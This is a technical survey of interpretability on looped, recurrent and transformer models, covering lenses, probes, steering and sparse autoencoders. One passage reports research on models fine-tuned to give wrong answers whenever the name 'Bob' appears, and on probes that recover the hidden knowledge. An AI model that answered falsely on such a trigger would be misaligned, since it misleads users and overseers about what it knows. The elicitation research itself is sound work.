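Interpretability code usually records activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs and stores the output under that layer's name. A looped model runs the same layers several times, so each pass overwrites the outputs stored from the previous one. The script still returns one vector of the right size for every layer, but all of them come from the last pass.

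In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) had to handle layers that run more than once before they could fit Jacobian lenses to Huginn and Ouro-2.6B. Their method, virtual unrolling, treats each run of a layer as a separate layer in a deeper network. Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, so it unrolls into 192 virtual layers, and its layer 10 becomes virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154. Gradients flow through the unrolled network in the usual way, so unrolling adds no approximation of its own.

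Unrolling fixed the recordings, but the readouts could still mislead. Wang and Reid first fitted the lens in the standard way, with the model's last state as its target. On Ouro, this lens produced punctuation throughout the first three loops, which could be mistaken for evidence that those loops hold nothing the model could put into words. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, and with these nearer targets the readouts had meaningful content from loop 2 onward. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the loop 1 readout showed only words like "boots" and "shoe", but by loop 2 it showed "Italy".

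Ouro's loop ends make good targets because its developers trained the output head to predict the next token from each one. For the same reason, the logit lens works well there without correction. The lens's top token matched the word the model went on to write at 64% to 71% of positions at the loop ends, but at only 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop.

### Does "Italy" survive the trip?

Wang and Reid used the boot riddle to find out why the distant target had failed. They chose pairs of layers that, according to independent checks, both represented Italy. They multiplied the earlier layer's state by the average Jacobian between the two layers, as a J-lens does before unembedding, and looked for Italy in the result. They ran the same test on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

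| Route | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity to the real later state | Does Italy arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The similarity score was lowest on Qwen, where the concept arrived, and higher across Ouro's loop boundary, where the concept was lost. Another common score, how often the lens's top token matches the model's final output, was only 2% on Qwen at this distance. A researcher who relied on either score would have rejected a working lens, and one who relied on similarity could also have accepted a broken one.

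These scores fail because a concept makes up only a small part of the residual stream. Suppose the part representing Italy accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length. A map that removes this part and preserves everything else scores a cosine similarity of 0.995. A map that preserves only this part scores 0.1, although its output contains the concept the researcher is looking for.

Averaging Jacobians over prompts can produce maps of the second kind. Jacobians from different prompts are mostly similar when the two layers are close together. As the layers get farther apart, the Jacobians differ more and cancel out in the average, which leaves only the few directions that have a similar effect on nearly every prompt. On Qwen, those directions still included the one for Italy.

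Wang and Reid think that Ouro's training explains the loss at the loop boundary. At the end of each loop, the model turns its content into a form close to a next-token prediction, and the next loop translates it back with a nonlinear computation. They describe the content as destroyed and then derived again. But Italy is present in both loops, so the information does get through, and the failure shows only that a fixed matrix can't track it across the boundary. The table also uses only one riddle, so anyone using a lens across a loop boundary should repeat the test with several concepts.

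### Huginn's window of two passes

Huginn's developers didn't train its output head on the end of every pass, and its lenses fail gradually with distance instead of at a boundary. Each lens worked reliably only in the one or two passes before its own target. Wang and Reid tested this with a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi:

| Target of the lens | Passes where "Tokyo" ranked first |
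|---|---|
| End of pass 4 | 2–3 |
| End of pass 8 | 7 |
| End of pass 12 | 10–11 |
| Model's output | 14–15 |

The four lenses together show that the answer is present from pass 2 or 3 onward. With only the last lens, Huginn would seem to find it near the end. This early appearance doesn't contradict the arithmetic result from Lu and colleagues, because Tokyo is the final answer and not an intermediate step like Japan.

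Gaps between the targets can also create a false trend. With the four lenses above, readable concepts appeared to accumulate from pass to pass because the later passes happened to be closer to a target. After Wang and Reid added 12 more lenses, one for every remaining pass, the number of readable concepts was roughly level through the middle of the model.

Shared weights reduce the work of fitting extra lenses. On Huginn, one lens can serve for many passes if it is used at the right distance from its target. The lenses for passes 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when compared at the same distance from their targets, but shifting the comparison by one pass lowered the similarity to 0.43.

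"Tokyo" appears in every pass, but the loop seems to keep recomputing it from the prompt rather than storing it. Huginn normally receives the encoded prompt again at the start of each pass. When Wang and Reid cut off this input partway through, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to around 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced the encoded prompt with a different one, the model answered the new question in all 30 trials, even when 12 passes had already run. An edit to the looped state is therefore likely to fade unless the researcher repeats it or also edits the input.

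### Edits that later loops undo

Wang and Reid measured this problem by swapping one concept for another in the middle of the computation and counting how often the answer changed to match. On Ouro, the swap worked in 38% of 192 trials when they applied it in loops 2, 3 and 4. It worked in 21% of trials when they applied it only in loop 2, 29% only in loop 3, and 25% only in loop 4. After an edit in loop 2 alone, the new answer often rose in the rankings, but the later loops then restored the original. An edit in loop 4 alone came too late, because the original answer was already well established.

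On Huginn, editing near the last target worked in 13% of trials, and adding edits near two earlier targets made no difference. Editing only near the second-to-last target worked in 3%. Some of these failures occurred because Huginn is a weak model, which answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

Removing only a single concept's direction can also make an important loop look unimportant. In loop 2 of Ouro, this edit left all 42 previously correct answers unchanged. Removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6 correct. As a control, removing ten random token directions in all the edited loops left 37 correct, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the damage.

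A model's state may still encode a concept that the model can no longer use. Liang and colleagues found that one of their small models marks each relation as "live" before using it and "consumed" afterwards. When they replaced a relation's live state with its consumed state, the model took the correct step in only 9.4% of cases. Adding a fixed "live" direction restored this to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The live direction was an average over many relations, so it couldn't have specified which relation to follow. This suggests that the consumed state still encoded the relation's identity and only its status had changed. A probe for the identity could therefore succeed on both states, even though the model acts only on the live one.

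### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba is the best-known family of language models that are recurrent over text. Each layer keeps a state $s_t$, which it updates at every token from the layer's input $x_t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept. If it multiplies a state entry by 0.9 at each token, 0.5% of that entry remains after 50 tokens. With a factor of 0.999, 95% remains. The layer processes the output $y_t$ further and adds the result to an ordinary residual stream, so Mamba still has the running sum across layers that lenses, probes and steering vectors rely on.

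*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) tested whether that is enough by trying three kinds of tool from transformer research on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent family. All three worked without major changes, and the results were similar to those on transformers of about the same size.

Steering was slightly weaker on the recurrent models than on the transformers. A steering vector changed the probability of the target behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba 2.8B and at most 0.2 on BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset. On both models, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, barely changed. Steering also had less effect on a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, but the effect was more consistent. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also steered behaviour. Steering both the state and the residual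 stream had only slightly more effect than steering one of them, perhaps because changing the stream already changes the state.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as on transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings rather than its recurrence. RWKV, which doesn't tie its embeddings, had much lower logit-lens perplexity in the same layers.

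In the third test, the researchers looked for knowledge that a model doesn't express. They fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best simple probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. A detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

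One probe's reported score of 0.52 on BTLM, against 0.76 on Mamba, is probably a copying error, because the full results in the extended version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), average 0.71 for BTLM. The full results also vary widely by task. On both models, the best simple probe was almost perfect on sentiment but close to guessing on modular arithmetic and squaring, so recurrence does not explain the low scores on those two tasks.

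The study is good evidence that tools for the residual stream carry over to recurrent models. It didn't cover tools that trace circuits or methods for reading concepts from the recurrent state.

### Reading the state itself

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid fitted one J-lens to Mamba's residual stream and another to its recurrent state. They scored both from 0 to 1 on the six sets of prompts that Anthropic had used to compare lenses.

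On Mamba-2, the state lens beat the residual lens on all six sets. It scored 0.795 to the residual lens's 0.460 on order of operations, and 0.706 to 0.303 on misspelled words. Combining the two was often better still. On multi-step questions, the residual lens scored 0.475, the state lens 0.557 and the combination 0.679. Scrambling the order of the state's entries lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the improvement came from the state's content, not its extra size. The best state lens also beat the residual lens on four or five of the six sets for Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3. That comparison slightly favours the state because the researchers used the better of two state lenses on each set.

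A lens that reads only the residual stream can miss a concept that Mamba stores in its recurrent state. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, so information from earlier tokens may be in the residual stream, the recurrent state or the keys and values stored for attention. Wang and Reid's combined lens doesn't read the keys and values, so failing to find a concept in Nemotron with it would be weak evidence that the concept is absent.

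Even when a concept was readable, edits also didn't always work as intended. Changing the state could make a model name a new concept, but on two-step questions the model often answered with the inserted concept instead of using it to work out the answer.

### Knockout and patching without attention

Attention knockout traces how a transformer uses earlier tokens by blocking attention from one position to another. Mamba has no attention weights to block, but its recurrence has an equivalent. Unrolling the state equation gives the influence of token $j$ on a later token $i$ as

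$$M_{i,j} = C_i \left(\prod_t A_t\right) B_j$$

where the product covers the updates between the two tokens. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set selected entries of this matrix to zero. They used 672 facts that all their models knew, such as who owns Beats Music, and blocked nine consecutive layers at a time.

Blocking the path from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token made the correct answer much less likely in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and the effect was largest in the same region of all three networks. But GPT-2 relied on the words describing the relation ("is owned by") mainly in its early layers, while Mamba relied on them in later ones. Unlike Mamba, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt.

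In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's influence on itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result, and until someone does, the size of a knockout effect in those layers is a poor measure of a path's importance. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so zeroing $M_{i,j}$ may not block all the information that passes between nearby tokens.

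In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a recurrent model, to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and how deeply brackets were nested. Patching the residual stream after layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score on the first task and 98.4% on the second. But deleting the single direction a probe had found around that depth barely affected accuracy on either task. At first, this seems to show that recurrent models spread information too widely for probes to be useful.

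The patching figures show that the stream contains the answer by layer 22, but not where the model computed it. Only one block remains after that layer, and the same patch one layer later recovers 100% by construction, so the figures are less impressive than they look. The deletions also weren't harmless at every depth, since removing a direction at layer 19 lowered accuracy on the bracket task by 46 percentage points.

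Jiang found that deleting one direction doesn't remove the information, whether or not it hurts the model. A new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the original. For example, if a model writes the same value in two coordinates, deleting one leaves a perfect copy in the other. When Jiang deleted up to 256 directions on the odd-or-even task, Mamba lost 89% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions reduced it by about 1%. Transformers showed the same pattern, so the harmless single deletions aren't evidence of anything special about recurrent models.

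### Checking the hooks and the distances

For a looped model, confirm that each hook stores one activation per pass and that the activations differ between passes. Wang and Reid's tests also check that the last recorded state reproduces the model's own output exactly. They found three further errors that give no warning:

- Huginn's code can run its passes with gradients switched off, which makes every Jacobian through the loop exactly zero. All tokens then get the same score, but sorting them still produces a "top ten". The test is to check for a non-zero Jacobian at every pass.
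- Huginn starts each run from fresh random noise, so two recordings of the same prompt may come from different computations. Fixing the random seed and running the prompt twice should give identical activations.
- Gradient checkpointing, a way to save memory, runs layers again during the backward pass. The hooks run again too and lose count of the passes, so it has to be off.

A different error can occur with Mamba, because its blocks return their output and the residual stream as two separate tensors. The stream after the block is the sum of the two. Jiang found that a script that saves only the second tensor records the stream as it was one block earlier. The relative error was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. If a probe reads one tensor and an edit changes the other, the two results describe different quantities. Comparing the recorded vector with the input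 to the next block would reveal the mistake.

Two studies of Huginn may disagree because of a difference of this kind. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens did worst on the fourth core block. Wang and Reid found that the lens gave the model's next word its highest probability at that block. The conflict could also arise because one study used arithmetic and the other used chat replies. Running both scripts on one prompt and comparing the saved vectors would show whether they recorded the same state.

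Once the recordings are right, the next step is to measure the distance over which the lens works. The test uses several prompts with a known concept that doesn't appear in the text, after some other method has confirmed that the concept is present at both the layer being read and the target. Plotting the concept's rank against the distance between the layer and the target shows where the lens stops working. A rank near half the vocabulary size is what chance would give, and readouts beyond the distance where this happens shouldn't count as evidence. Comparisons between passes should use equal distances.

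The lens directions should also pass a causal test at the distances where they will be used. Ouro kept 71% of its correct answers and Huginn kept 61% after the direction for the tested concept was removed, while both kept all of them after the direction for an unrelated word was removed.

Trends across layers also need checking, because they can depend on how the researcher counts concepts. Wang and Reid compared the lens's top eight tokens with those chosen by a method that rebuilds each state from a small set of token directions. The two lists shared only 7% to 24% of their tokens on average. In the lens's lists, words that Qwen represented internally but hadn't written became much rarer than the written ones in the last layers. The second method didn't show this difference, which arose because the written words displaced the others from the lens's eight-token list.

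For models that are recurrent over text, distance also includes the number of tokens since the model read something. A simple test is to put a known word early in a prompt, add increasing amounts of unrelated text, and see when the state lens stops finding the word. Asking the model to repeat the word at each length helps separate forgetting from a failure of the lens. If the model can still repeat the word when the lens no longer finds it, the lens doesn't work at that distance.

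## Are the model's concepts straight directions?

Most probes and steering vectors treat a concept as a linear direction, a fixed vector whose presence in an activation stands for the concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It bundles together three claims:

1. A linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
2. Adding the concept's vector changes the model's behaviour in proportion to the amount added.
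3. Concepts combine by addition, so the activation for two concepts together is the sum of their vectors.

People often test the first claim and then rely on the others, but each can hold without the rest. Suppose a model stores a number $t$ as $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, which traces a helix. A linear probe can read $t$ perfectly from the third coordinate, but if the later layers use only the first two, adding to the third doesn't change the model's output.

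A direction can also affect the output even when no probe can find a concept in it. Suppose a model's output is $x + y$, and $y$ is zero on every ordinary input. No probe can find a concept in $y$ because $y$ never varies, but adding to $y$ still changes the output by the amount added.

As an example for the third claim, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), a linear probe can pick out any day, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the others. But no fixed vector moves every day forward by two days, which takes a rotation. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), and adding it to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41). That point is far outside the circle and closer to Thursday than to Saturday or any other day.

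### "Black" or "mine"?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) looked for the board state in the model's activations with probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, which suggested that the model stored the board state in a nonlinear form.

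A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Adding and subtracting the probes' directions also controlled the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the relative labels suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend on where the player's and the opponent's pieces are, not on their colours.

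The wrong labels can make a linear representation look nonlinear. For example, let $s$ be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A piece is black when $s$ and $t$ have the same sign, so the black cases $(s, t)$ are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though $s$ and $t$ each have their own direction. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying them.

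Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report a similar case. They trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions until it completed 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got past about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Sudoku's rules are about these facts, and the model relied on them. When they edited the three directions for a cell so that its digit seemed to be taken, the model's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

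The same experiment shows how a good probe can seem to fail. Probes fitted at the start of a puzzle lost nearly all their accuracy as the grid filled up, but their AUROC stayed at 1.0, meaning they still ranked the cases perfectly. Only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" had stopped working, because few digits are present at the start of a puzzle and most are present late. The same problem can occur when a probe is used on a new kind of text, so AUROC is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

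So when a linear probe fails on a new model, the labels are the first thing to change. If many sets of labels are tried, one may succeed by luck. Testing the successful set on fresh data, and then with an edit like the one on Sudoku, guards against this.

### Concepts on curves

Some concepts need more than one direction, regardless of how they are labeled. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the model's point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about that other day.

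A model may have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, which a probe with two outputs can read. It violates only the stricter assumption that each concept has one direction.

A linear probe can be highly accurate even when the model represents a quantity along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far on the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve through six dimensions. Moving the activation to a different point on the curve changed whether the model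 started a new line. According to the paper, one dimension can't keep so many values distinct, and a separate dimension for each would be wasteful. The researchers also ran into the labelling problem. Their first probes made little progress, and they later realised that they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

Curves matter for steering because a straight path between two points on a circle passes through the circle's interior, where ordinary activations never lie. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days of the week in order, while steering along the straight path made it jump between non-adjacent days. On some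 tasks, unrelated tokens outranked every sensible answer near the midpoint of the straight path. Averaged over days, months, letters and ages, outputs were 2.8 times closer to the model's unsteered outputs on the curved path than on the straight one.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday probably doesn't represent something halfway between them. Steering around the same kind of circle at layer 2 of the same model barely changed the output near each day, but changed it quickly in between. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a smooth change there is weak evidence of how the model represents the concept in earlier layers.

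Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but with exact clock times the shifts reached at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute. Adding a vector of the same length along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours. The step-like response comes partly from the model's output scores for the day names, and days are discrete, so other circles may behave differently.

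Concepts with a continuous range are better candidates for a smooth curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved representations for many such concepts, and reports that moving along the curves for colour and temperature changed the model's descriptions smoothly. Repeating this from an early layer would show whether the smoothness is limited to late layers.

The third claim, addition, can also fail on a curved surface. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. It added the shift caused by changing only the mean to the shift caused by changing only the spread, and found that the result didn't match real activations in which both had changed. The best direction for reading the mean also rotated as the mean changed, so a probe fitted on small values could misread large ones.

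### A network that stores position by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a representation that no direction can capture. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and encoded its position in the size of the vector.

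Suppose the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A total of 1.01 along the direction for "a" then means that "a" came first and third. To tell whether "a" came third, a probe has to separate 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.11 from 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, which no single threshold can do. The first claim therefore fails, although the third holds because the symbols combine by addition. The network recovers the sequence by reading the symbol with the largest size, subtracting it and moving on to the next.

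The researchers tested three hypotheses by editing a stored sequence and counting how often the network then produced the edited version.

| Hypothesis behind the edit | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Size shows position | 87% | 91% | 94% |

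The last row needs careful interpretation. Edits based on size also worked on the largest networks, although those networks have a separate subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding the edit assumes. On the 64-unit networks, both the linear probe and an ordinary nonlinear probe failed, and only probes that decoded one symbol at a time succeeded. Information can therefore be present even when both standard probes fail. Nobody has shown that large language models store anything this way, and Csordás and colleagues say they don't know whether it would be useful on realistic tasks.

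### How much of the result comes from the probe?

A nonlinear probe can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn things that the model didn't. For example, a probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on could memorise each word's usual label, such as "verb" for "walk", and score well even if the model didn't represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it in two steps. First, give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective. Then relabel the whole dataset accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it. The gap between the two scores is the selectivity:

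$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

If a nonlinear probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. A linear probe that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points and is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

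The control assumes that activations contain nothing useful for predicting the random labels, but those labels depend on which word it is, and activations usually contain that information. A high control score can therefore reflect activations that clearly encode the word, as well as a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

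The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept that shortcut but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

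A control of this kind would not have revealed the mistake on Othello, because the colour of each piece can be worked out from the activations. A selective nonlinear probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model stores it under those labels or uses it. On Mamba, deleting a probe's direction barely affected the model, although patching the same stream did affect it.

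### Flexible maps can fit untrained networks

Interventions seem useful here because they test what the model uses. One intervention method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher trains a reversible map that turns a layer's activation into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies those numbers from one input's run into another's, converts the result back to an activation, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

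*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because under a few assumptions every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. One assumption is that each input produces a different activation at every layer, so the map can tell all the inputs apart. Another is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it, so the map can pick one for whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can then act as a lookup table and compute the algorithm's results itself.

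The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but the experiments show that it's possible. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia language models that still had random weights, with 100% accuracy on examples not used to train the maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to that score only after the model was fully trained. On a simpler logic task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map, including the nonlinear ones, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the map they used.

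A linear map can miss some representations, such as the one that stores position by size, but its success is evidence about what the network learned in training. A nonlinear map may succeed even on an untrained network, so it needs the same test on an untrained copy, and only the trained network's margin over that copy counts as evidence.

### Steering 36 models

The most direct test of a published steering method is to try it on models its inventors didn't use. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods this way on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

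DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability, as read through the logit lens, rises between an earlier layer and the last. It helped on the first generation of Llama and on Pythia. It did little on most of the other models, and on Qwen 2 72B it lowered one measure of truthfulness from 0.63 to 0.46. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. But in most of these models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers jumped at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to distinguish them.

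The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and the researcher uses it to replace the activation in a prompt without them. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produce.

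| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are biased upward because the search keeps the best of many settings, using only 50 test words per task. Even so, in almost a quarter of the combinations, the function vector never reached half of the five-example accuracy.

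Function vectors also assume that a small number of heads carry the task, but Mistral-v0.3 7B needed 128 heads, an eighth of the total, before it could name capital cities, and it kept improving up to 512. Both methods assume that at least one layer will respond to the vector, but on some models none did. None of the design features the researchers compared, such as the number of layers and the type of attention, predicted which models would fail, so checking a new model's configuration file can't replace testing the methods on it.

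The failures are weaker evidence against linear directions themselves. DoLa adjusts the output probabilities and never adds a vector to an activation. A function vector built from the wrong heads would fail even if the model had a good direction for the task.

### Injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 405B

Steering can also fail because the added vector damages the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 promptly and coherently detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

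An independent researcher tried to reproduce this on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with two of the same concepts, "love" and "all caps". The model met the full standard in none of 400 trials and raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, with 20 trials at each setting, a true success rate of 20% at even one setting would produce no successes only about 1% of the time.

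The meaning of the result is less clear. At low strengths, Llama wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. At higher strengths it named the concept, but the text broke down into strings of "caps caps caps". For "all caps", the change came at a strength of around 11, and a finer search near that point still found no trial that met the full standard. So the vector may have disrupted the computation that the experiment needed to test, and text that incoherent can't show whether Llama is able to report on its own states.

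The researcher favors the explanation that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. That could be right, but the experiment also used a compressed 8-bit version of Llama and different injection code. Measuring how much the vector harms an unrelated task, such as predicting ordinary text, would help show whether Llama lacks the ability or the vector is damaging the model.

### Testing a direction on a new model

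A good first test is to train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on the same labels, each with its own control. If both are accurate and selective, the concept is linearly readable. If only the nonlinear probe is, it is worth trying other labels before concluding that the representation is nonlinear. For a concept with ordered values, plotting the average activations for each value also helps, because it would reveal a circle or a twisting curve that would not show up in a high probe score.

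A dose-response curve tests the second claim. It plots the target behaviour and the perplexity on ordinary text as the vector is added at a range of strengths, including negative ones. Strengths should be set as a fraction of the typical activation's length, since a strength of 10 can be tiny in one model and overwhelming in another. Logits are a better measure of the behaviour than probabilities, which can make equal effects look unequal. If each equal increase in strength adds 2 to a token's logit relative to the alternatives, its probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.98. A straight line supports the claim, and a line that rises in steps suggests separate states like the seven days. If perplexity climbs before the behaviour changes, the vector has no usable range on that model.

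The same measurements can test whether concepts combine by addition. The test compares the effect of adding two concept vectors at once with the sum of their separate effects. Sparse autoencoders also depend on this claim, because they rebuild each activation as a sum of dictionary entries.

Each curve should be compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and position. In the weekday experiment, the time-of-day direction shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours, which was convincing because a random vector changed it by less than two minutes. A single random vector isn't enough to show that the concept's vector stands out, so the comparison should include many. Random vectors can still be too weak a test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they barely overlap with the few directions in which activations normally vary. A stricter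 test uses the difference between the average activations for two unrelated topics, scaled to the same length.

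## Does a sparse autoencoder find structure that training put there?

A probe tests for a concept researchers chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary and researchers name the entries afterwards. Some entries may reflect patterns in the text or the way the SAE was trained, and the usual quality scores are poor at distinguishing these from entries that reflect what the network learned.

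### What the dictionary assumes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and the matching number in $z$ gives its strength. The function $f$ keeps most entries at zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, and the training loss adds a penalty on the total strength:

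$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

A newer design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each activation and so doesn't need the penalty.

This setup assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which is doubtful for concepts that the model represents along a curve. It also assumes that the dictionary is large enough to hold the whole set. The riskiest assumption is that entries with readable labels and a good reconstruction must be the features the model uses. This is risky because the loss doesn't measure what the model does with the activation.

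For example, suppose a model stores "red" along (1, 0) and "apple" along (0, 1), and the two always occur together in the training text. The activation is then (1, 1). Two separate entries rebuild it at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red apple" entry along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well at a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the merged entry, even if the model's later layers read the two concepts separately.

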